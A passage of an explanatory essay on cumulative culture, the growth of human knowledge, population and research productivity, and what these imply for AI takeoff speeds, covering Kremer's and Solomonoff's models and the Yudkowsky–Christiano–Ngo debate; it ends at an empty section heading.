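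This is a good illustration of a threshold, but the threshold doesn't separate humans from apes. Every brain has a fixed amount of memory, so an unaided human also fails if the string is long enough. People even struggle with sentences such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which places one clause inside another only twice. With paper, a person could check a string of almost any length, so humans cross this threshold partly because of a tool they invented.

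### Which human advantages lie on a shared scale?

For every species, we can use the same units to measure how many trials it takes to learn a rule, how many items fit in memory and how long a memory lasts. Humans have an advantage on some of these measures, but we can't use them to work out how many times more capable humans are overall. In the table above, humans outperform the other species by a factor of 1.5 for remembered positions, about 3 for the length of utterances and about 13 for learning sequences. Each ratio is meaningful for its own task, but there is no reason to prefer one of them as the ratio for intelligence.

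Tool use is a harder case. Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool and humans use many more, so we can place both species on one scale by counting kinds of tool. But humans often use one tool to make another, which other animals rarely do in the wild. We could treat this as a second step on a scale of nested actions, or as the start of a new kind of ability. A species that can use a stone to shape an axe, and the axe to build a boat, can do things it could not do with any number of tools used separately.

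Other human advantages, such as the ability to prove a theorem, have no obvious counterpart in animals. A chimpanzee would score zero, so we can't express our advantage as a ratio. Yet not every human has these abilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of exact large numbers, which people can represent only if their culture supplies words or symbols for them. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no such words and no exact concept of large numbers. Counting to a hundred is therefore unique to humans but not universal among them, although every healthy human brain seems able to learn it.

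A difference of kind may grow out of a difference of degree, and this is the most important possibility for the meaning of "superintelligence". If so, the first and fourth views each describe part of what happened. Humans have more memory and learn faster than apes, as we would expect on the relative view, and at some point these advantages would have let them understand things that apes can't understand at all.

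But a threshold of this sort might not be the last. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend, just as ABAB is for a mind that can hold only three items. Deutsch replies that we can use pencil and paper, but that helps less with patterns nobody has noticed yet. Adler's example of ice also allows for a second threshold, since water turns to steam if we keep heating it. Anyone defending the fourth view needs a reason to think that minds have only one such threshold.

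## How fast human knowledge has grown, and by what means

People invented writing, mathematics and science within a few thousand years, while their brains did not grow, so something other than brain size must have accelerated. The candidates are test scores, the stock of techniques, scientific knowledge, population and economic output.

### What accelerated?

Intelligence tests come closest to measuring what an individual mind can do, and average scores have risen. The rise doesn't show in the average IQ, which publishers keep at 100 by rescaling their tests from time to time. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn compared people's results on old and new versions and found that each generation did better than the last, a pattern now called the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) puts the gain at about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and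 2013.

At that rate, a person who was average a century ago would score about 72 by today's standards, barely above the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Flynn found it absurd to conclude that nearly half of that generation had been intellectually disabled. He thought that schools and modern work had taught people to use abstract categories and reason about hypothetical cases, which the tests reward. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and small on vocabulary and arithmetic, as his explanation predicts. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, also look to culture to explain the rise.

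In several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, IQ scores have since fallen. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so a change in which families had the most children can't explain it.

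The other candidates grew much faster.

| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | Tripled in three million years | 1.9 million years |
| IQ scores | Up about 28 points in a century, then down in some countries | None, because the scale has no true zero |
| World population | From about 4 million to 8 billion in 12,000 years | 1,100 years on average, 48 years for the latest doubling |
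| United States patents granted | From 1 million in 1911 to 10 million in 2018 | 32 years |
| World economic output | Up about sevenfold between 1950 and 2000 | 18 years |
| Scientific publications | Steady growth since the seventeenth century | About 17 years |

The figure for publications comes from *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2021) by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues. Many papers and patents add little to knowledge, so counting them is a poor way to measure it. But every steep curve in the table describes a whole society, while the two measures of individuals changed slowly or reversed. In the terms set out at the start, knowledge and power accelerated, but there is no good evidence that the ability of individual brains did.

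### From the first stone tools to science

The sequence of major inventions seems to show the same pattern. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago. Oldowan tools, simple flakes struck from a hand-held stone, appeared about 2.9 million years ago.

| Event | Years ago | Years until the next event |
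|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3,300,000 | 400,000 |
| First Oldowan tools | 2,900,000 | 2,300,000 |
| Toolmaking becomes much more complex | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Anatomically modern humans | 300,000 | 288,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 | 6,700 |
| Writing | 5,300 | 4,900 |
| Modern science | 400 | |

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, dated the change in toolmaking to 600,000 years ago. They wanted to know when toolmaking became more complex than one individual could invent. A stone tool doesn't show how its maker learned the method, so they counted the steps in each method and compared the totals with those for chimpanzees and other primates, people with no experience of working stone, and a procedure that struck flakes at random, none of which had a tradition to build on.

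According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmaking methods had one to six steps until about 1.8 million years ago, within the range of the untaught toolmakers. From then until 600,000 years ago, they had four to seven steps, slightly exceeding that range. After that, they had five to 18. The longest methods therefore stayed at six or seven steps for 2.7 million years and then more than doubled in length.

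According to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, toolmakers using one of the new methods, the Levallois technique, removed some flakes only so that they could remove others, until a final blow freed a finished tool from the stone. People also began to fix stone blades to handles with adhesives that needed careful heating. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites experiments with people today which indicate that many such tools are difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching.

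The limit of individual invention may be higher than seven steps, because a novice who tries for an afternoon may achieve less than an untaught expert could in a lifetime. Complex techniques could also be older than the surviving stone tools indicate, since wood and fibre rarely last. The size of the jump also depends on what we count. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts levels of nesting, where one action serves another, and finds four for an Oldowan flake and six for a flake from the late Acheulean, part of the handaxe tradition.

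*Game-Changing Innovations* shows with a mathematical model that culture can produce such a jump without a change in the brain, for instance when an invention lets the population grow and the larger population then invents more. The model can also produce gradual change, which a patchy archaeological record can make look sudden.

### How knowledge accumulates

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone improves a technique, others copy the improved version, and the next improvement starts from there. If people copied badly, the improvement would be lost when its inventor died, and the next generation would have to start again.

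A simple calculation shows why accurate copying matters. Suppose that each master of a technique has two pupils, and that a pupil learns each step correctly 95% of the time. The chance of learning all n steps of a technique is then 0.95ⁿ. With six steps it is 74%, so each master leaves about 1.5 competent successors on average and the technique spreads. With 18 steps it is 40%, so each master leaves only 0.8 successors on average and the technique eventually disappears. The longest technique that can survive has 13 steps. If pupils learned each step correctly 99% of the time, the limit would be 68 steps.

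In this example, a small improvement in copying allows a far larger stock of techniques. A difference of degree between individuals can therefore become a much greater difference between societies, which is one possible explanation for the gap between humans and apes.

Teaching and language make copying more accurate. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes a study by Lewis Dean and colleagues, who gave the same puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The more advanced, multi-step solutions spread only among the children, who often taught one another, imitated and shared. But children don't automatically build on what they see. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) asked 80 children aged four to six to build the tallest tower they could from sticks and modelling clay. The children worked in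 chains of ten, and each saw earlier children's towers, but the chains didn't produce towers beyond what a child could build alone.

A larger population also has more inventors and more people to copy from. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe societies as "collective brains", whose members produce inventions together without anyone needing to be exceptional. They argue that the rate of innovation depends mainly on how well people are connected, how accurately they copy and how much their ideas differ. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Such coincidences would be hard to explain if each discovery had depended entirely on one genius.

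The members of a collective brain don't need to understand what they are doing. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews experiments in which people pass an object or a solution along a chain. In some of them, people improved the object by copying the most successful versions, although nobody understood why the changes worked.

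However, these experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger groups help. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people and found that larger groups were better at preserving a complex technique. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from an experiment in which 543 people made paper planes. Each participant in a chain could study planes by one, two or four members of the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations when participants saw one person's planes, but not when they saw planes by two or four people, even though the larger groups had better planes to copy. The extra planes may have overloaded participants' memory, so they failed to pick out the best. Those who saw one person's planes improved about as much as people who just kept practising alone, so in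 this experiment progress came mainly from trial and error.

Paper planes are also easy to make without any tradition, so we can learn little from the experiment about techniques that no one could invent alone. It does show that a larger population helps only if its members can find and remember the best ideas.

Writing helps people preserve and share knowledge. An unwritten technique survives only if someone in every generation remembers it, whereas a written one can be relearned from a book after a gap. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, sixteen years after his death. Written records also let people check a claim against the original and learn from someone they will never meet. Printing made copies cheap, and from the seventeenth century, scientific journals gave researchers a regular way to publish results for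 others to test.

### The Tasmanian case

If knowledge belongs to a society, the society should be able to lose it while its members' brains stay the same. Tasmania is the best-known example. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

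The archaeological record suggests that some of this difference was a loss. At one site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared across the island a little earlier, and later Tasmanians refused fish in disgust when Europeans offered it.

Henrich explains the losses with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people fall short, but a few do better than their model through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average change in skill is:

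change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. The best copy is usually better in a larger group, so the next generation starts from a higher level.

Suppose that α is seven times β for a simple skill and nine times β for a complex one. In a group of 10,000, the simple skill improves by 2.8β a generation and the complex one by 0.8β. If the group shrinks to 4,000, the simple skill still improves by 1.9β, but the complex one declines by 0.1β. This matches Henrich's account of the Tasmanians, who slightly improved some basic stone tools but lost more complex technologies.

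Critics dispute both the losses and the model. Henrich mentions an argument that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. He replies that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool coast had never learned to fish. According to a review of the archaeological record cited in the paper-plane study, the Tasmanians lost only simple bone tools and later made more complex things such as canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* adds that some small populations maintain very complex technologies, and that the effect of population size is much weaker under more realistic assumptions.

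Comparisons of other societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. The review cited in the paper-plane study found no such pattern among hunter-gatherers. Contact between groups may explain part of the difference, because a small band that often meets its neighbours can learn from far more people than it contains. In the simulations of *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, the correlation between population and cultural complexity rose from 0.27 to 0.47 as distant groups copied one another more often.

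We therefore can't be confident that a shrinking population made the Tasmanians lose their tools. But the comparison with Australia still shows that two societies can have very different equipment without any known difference in their members' brains, so a visitor who judged their intelligence by their equipment would have been wrong.

### Cumulative culture in other animals

Two experiments published on the same day in 2024 challenge researchers' long-held view that only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented themselves. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one. Only the second push led to sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and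 no bee opened one.

The researchers then trained a few bees to open the box. Training took about two days per bee and required a temporary reward for the first push. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a trained one, five learned to open the box. They had at most 13 hours with it, while the colonies without a demonstrator had 36 or 72 hours.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tried something similar with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed this in three months. The researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 of the others then learned the skill. One of them, Rachel, succeeded after watching nine times from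 close by. Another chimpanzee, Renate, saw it 406 times and never learned.

These results count against the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which holds that apes don't copy know-how and that each ape could reinvent the behaviours that make up its group's traditions. Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that three months is a short time, and that chimpanzees may learn from others where to look and which objects matter without copying their actions. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that chimpanzees failed even after demonstrations, though they may have lacked motivation.

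Humans devised the skills used in both 2024 experiments, so the results show that bees and chimpanzees can learn a skill they did not invent, but not that one animal improves it and another builds on the improvement. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes some evidence for that in bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over decades they travelled further and became better at reaching fresh grass. The same review reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for over 4,000 years, so a tradition can last a long time without leading to much else. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals limited, circumstantial and contested.

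In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman accept that animal cultures accumulate but argue that the accumulation eventually stops. Young leafcutter ant queens, for example, have carried fungus from their mothers' nests for millions of years, and the fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives, but the ants haven't moved on to other crops. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that humans can keep accumulating culture because they can plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. Making breakfast, for instance, includes getting out the pots, cooking and serving, each with its own steps.

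The proposal resembles the view that humans have crossed a decisive threshold, but it is hard to test. Nobody can observe an endless process, and a culture that has stopped developing may look the same as one that has paused. An observer a million years ago would have seen our ancestors using methods of four to seven steps and might have concluded that their culture had reached its limit too.

### Cultural and biological change

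People often say that culture evolves faster than genes, but few have measured it. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses, and compared them with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. He used a unit called the darwin, with time in millions of years:

rate = |ln(later size ÷ earlier size)| ÷ time

The average was 4,709 darwins for objects and 3,187 for animals, but this comparison is misleading because rates of both kinds look faster over short intervals. Suppose potters make their bowls 10% wider one year and then keep the new size for 999 years. The rate is about 95,000 darwins over the first year but about 95 over the whole thousand years. Reversals have a similar effect. If the average beak size in a finch population increases during a drought and decreases again in wet years, we see rapid change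 over one year and none over ten.

Perreault therefore compared objects and animals over equal intervals. Over a month, both changed by about 1%, but the difference grew with time. Over a year, a typical object changed by 2.2% and a typical animal by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42% and 6%. Perreault suggests that culture changes faster because people can change a technique deliberately instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and because they can learn from anyone, not just their parents.

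His results also weaken the impression that change in material culture has kept speeding up. Archaeologists can date recent objects precisely and so measure change over short intervals, which makes recent change look faster even if the pace is constant. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration. His figures also measure traits such as the width of an arrowhead or the thickness of a pot, which are weak evidence of how much the maker knew.

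The same check gives a different result for world population, whose growth did accelerate when measured over equal intervals. The economist Michael Kremer used estimates of about 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000, an increase of 56%. In the next thousand years, the population grew about 23-fold.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Kremer (1993) offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology grows faster when there are more people. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because families grew until food was scarce again. Together, these assumptions give:

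growth rate of population = k × population

In this model, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it is constant. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250 and 125, and the population would become infinite within 2,000 years. Actual growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because the second assumption stopped being true as people in richer societies had fewer children.

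Kremer also tested the model on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. Under the model, larger regions should have had more inventors, and therefore more advanced technology and denser populations. In about 1500, there were roughly 4.9 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia, and the population of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out. This fits the model, but there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

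In Kremer's model, the number of people is enough to produce the acceleration. No one has to become more intelligent, and every person can have the same brain and the same chance of inventing something.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the same history into three periods of steady exponential growth, which fit estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth was therefore about 280 times as fast in the second period as in the first, and 60 times as fast in the third as in the second. Hanson estimated that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, or about eight doublings, which would take two million years at the first rate and 120 years at the third.

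In Kremer's model the growth rate rises continuously, while in Hanson's it stays constant for long periods and then changes abruptly. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because nobody recorded output in prehistory and the early figures are mostly guesses about how many people were alive. Hanson's model also includes only two changes of mode, which is very little evidence for expecting another, whether from AI or anything else.

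### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much broader claim about acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis showed how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis showed the time until the next one. Both scales were logarithmic, and the points fell close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present. Kurzweil saw this as evidence for a "law of accelerating returns" that governs both evolution and technology.

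Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, objected that Kurzweil had selected milestones that fit. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose someone picks one milestone from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart solely because of how the milestones were chosen. A writer in the year 1000 who chose milestones the same way would have found the same acceleration leading up to their own time. Kevin Kelly made this point when he wrote that the singularity is always near.

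Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen events selectively by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a museum. This protects against one person's preferences, but the compilers all lived at about the same time and probably shared the same bias towards the present. The shrinking gaps in the timeline above are open to the same objection. The timeline lists three events from the last 12,000 years, and a historian could easily add ironworking and printing or leave out writing.

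Kurzweil's charts of computing power are more reliable because they show how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money could buy, a measure that means the same thing in 1950 as in 2000. They support a claim about the price of computing, but they don't establish a law for all of evolution.

### More researchers for the same progress

Even where progress has been steady, it has taken more and more people to sustain it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divide growth into two factors:

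growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace has grown 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. For the United States economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant.

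Accumulated knowledge may itself be part of the reason. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. He found that, over time, American inventors became older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Collective knowledge can keep growing when individuals can't learn more, but it has to be divided among more people.

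Whether research productivity has fallen depends on how we measure progress. Bloom and his colleagues count each doubling as the same amount of progress, even though doubling a billion transistors adds a million times as many as doubling a thousand. If we count transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. Doublings are the better measure for economic growth, which economists record in percentages, but neither method measures how much new knowledge was gained.

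The number of researchers is easier to count, and it can't keep growing this fast. It has risen much faster than the population because governments and companies hired a larger share of people to do research, and more countries started doing research. That share can't exceed 100%, and the world's population is growing by less than 1% a year.

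## What the comparison with evolution implies for an intelligence explosion

The number of human researchers can't keep growing as fast as it has, but if machines did the research that leads to better machines, progress would no longer depend on how many people societies can train and employ. I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. Whether he was right depends on how much further progress each improvement makes possible, and both his defenders and his critics have looked to human evolution for evidence.

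### Three kinds of growth

A simple model of self-improvement has one equation:

rate of improvement = constant × Iᵃ

Here I is the intelligence of the best machines, and a describes how strongly extra intelligence speeds up research. If a is 0, machines improve by the same amount every year. If a is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and if a is 2, it improves four times as fast.

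The table shows three machines that start with an intelligence of 1 and initially improve at a rate of 10% a year.

| Years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | No value |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | No value |

When a is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. With a at 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7. When a is 1, every doubling takes the same time, here 6.9 years. When a is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. With a at 2, as in Kremer's model of world population, doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, and intelligence becomes infinite after ten years.

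Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a model with *a* above 1 must fail before it reaches infinity. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many people who predict a technological singularity expect only exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. He adds that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the value of *a* also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

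The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and the reaction sustains itself if each neutron leads on average to at least one more. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves itself by rewriting its software could complete many rounds in the time another needs to build a chip factory.

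### A doubling time that keeps halving

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while humans design them, and that AI researchers running on those computers then take over. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

However many doublings we add, the sum never exceeds four years, so computers would become infinitely fast by then.

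This is a simplified version of an argument by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every four years. He also assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that someone would spend a fixed sum each year on adding artificial members. If c is the size of the community, with the human one counted as 1, these assumptions give:

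growth of c = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + R

R is the annual spending. If R is 1, one year's spending at the initial prices would buy artificial researchers equivalent to the whole human community. When c is large, the other terms hardly matter and growth is proportional to c², the case where a is 2. The community becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

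Solomonoff took the infinite number of researchers in the equations as a sign that they would stop being valid, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. He said the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he acknowledged that past performance was the only reason to expect more of them.

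The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. But for computer chips, each doubling took about 15% more work than the last, since the number of researchers needed to maintain the pace grew 18-fold over roughly 21 doublings. If we include this increase in the series, the doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and the total is about 4.7 years instead of 4. A decline in research productivity this slow would delay the explosion by only about eight months.

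The time needed for physical work is a more serious obstacle. If each doubling also requires a year of factory construction that faster thinking can't shorten, the doublings take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, and never less than one year. Growth approaches one doubling a year, which is extremely fast but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. The four-year result therefore depends on faster thinking shortening every part of the process.

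The gains might also shrink. In Walsh's example, each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and the second 1.5, the next two reach 1.75 and 1.875. The machines could keep improving forever without becoming twice as intelligent as the first.

### The argument from human evolution

We can't observe how much a machine would gain from each round of self-improvement, so Yudkowsky looks at what evolution gained from improving brains. He argues against what he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort. In that case, each further unit of performance might take ten times as much work as the last, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.

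Yudkowsky finds no sign in human evolution that steady gains in intelligence required exponential increases in time or brain size. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin, and did not need a brain a hundred times as large. By his figures, the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to how the brain works. He admits that comparing the intervals is a great simplification. Still, anyone who thinks such gains always need exponentially more hardware has to explain why human evolution was an exception.

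A second argument concerns the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If additional thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should favour a slightly smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. But if cheaper light makes people want much more of it, they may spend more than before, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Our ancestors' brains grew as they improved, so Yudkowsky infers that better ways of thinking made extra brain tissue more valuable.

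This counts against sharply diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how large the returns were. Natural selection favors having surviving children, not intelligence itself, and Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. If so, our ancestors' brains could have kept improving at a steady pace even if each improvement was harder than the last.

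Natural selection improved hominins' brains, but it didn't work any faster as they became more intelligent. An AI that does AI research would take over the role of natural selection and speed up its own improvement as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky expects such a system either to take off quickly or to get stuck because it can't find improvements as significant as those of long-term evolution.

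The growth model shows how much this step requires. Suppose that intelligence is proportional to the total amount of work that has gone into improving it, raised to the power p. If minds then do this work themselves, at a speed proportional to their intelligence, then:

a = 2 − 1 ÷ p

If p is 0.5, a is 0 and machines improve at a constant rate. If p is 1, a is 1 and growth is exponential. If p is 1.5, a is about 1.33 and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Yudkowsky describes the historical curve as linear or moderately steeper than linear, which means a p of 1 or slightly more. That is at the boundary between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. To tell which to expect, we would need a scale for the intelligence of extinct hominins and another for the strength of selection, and we have neither.

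Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a more modest lesson from hominins in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He showed a chart of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Most mammals lie near one line, but hominins lie near a steeper one. Sutskever presented this as a precedent for finding a new way to scale AI when developers were running out of new text for training. The chart shows that a long-standing relationship can change, but it relates brain mass to body mass rather than to intelligence, so it provides no estimate of a.

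### What natural selection favoured

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply to the argument from evolution. He argues that natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees that could make technology, do science or accumulate culture, because their survival depends mostly on other things. Small changes could therefore have made their ancestors much better at these tasks. When these skills later became more useful, they could improve very quickly. Christiano adds that culture mainly benefits groups, while natural selection acts largely on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know.

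AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system more useful than the last. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow fairly continuously, with very powerful AI arriving only after slightly less powerful AI has transformed the economy. He defines such a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% recently, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

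Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the point in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021). Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability from the start, but he argues that the human case is still evidence about how minds work. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to an ape's life into one that could master metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics, though natural selection had not prepared it for any of them. A small change in design can therefore make a mind capable in many new fields at once, whether or not anyone was aiming for that.

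Yudkowsky also disputes the idea that a slightly worse system will have only slightly less effect. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they have far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. He is right that gradual change in a design doesn't guarantee gradual change in what it can do, but this doesn't show that AI will follow the same pattern. An animal has to do everything needed for survival by itself, whereas people can do the parts of a job that an AI system can't. An AI with 95% of the necessary skills might therefore be very useful.

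In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that natural selection missed simple changes that could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers won't miss comparable opportunities. Ngo gives the first a 50% probability and the second 30%. If both have to be true and they are independent, Christiano's reply has a 15% chance of being right.

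The first claim is uncertain because culture may have been of little use to animals without other abilities. Slightly more accurate copying can sustain far more techniques, so a gradual improvement in memory or attention could make culture useful quite suddenly, and the same might happen in AI. Ngo thought it slightly more likely (45% against 40%) that culture would have been useful earlier but natural selection didn't directly favour it, and gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals with weaker general and social abilities.

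Ngo doubts the second claim partly because researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) explained the limits of simple ones, and neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. In addition, developers of modern systems choose a training method and a goal, and the method adjusts the system's internal settings automatically. If developers can't specify the abilities they want, they may train on tasks that are easy to score and hope other abilities follow. That would make AI training more like natural selection than Christiano assumes.

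An overlooked idea can have a larger effect if computing power grows before someone finds it. Suppose that an idea makes any system ten times as capable, and that growth in computing power alone doubles capability each year. Finding the idea today would raise capability from 1 to 10. Finding it three years later would raise capability from 8 to 80, a jump of 72 instead of 9, though the ratio is the same. If the idea only replaced computing power that developers could have bought, its effect would shrink as computing became cheaper. Ngo thought that AI had been moving from the second situation towards the first, but he was very uncertain.

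Despite these doubts, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He describes his probabilities as very rough, and his two claims cover only a small part of what might determine its speed.

### Knowledge that outlives its learner

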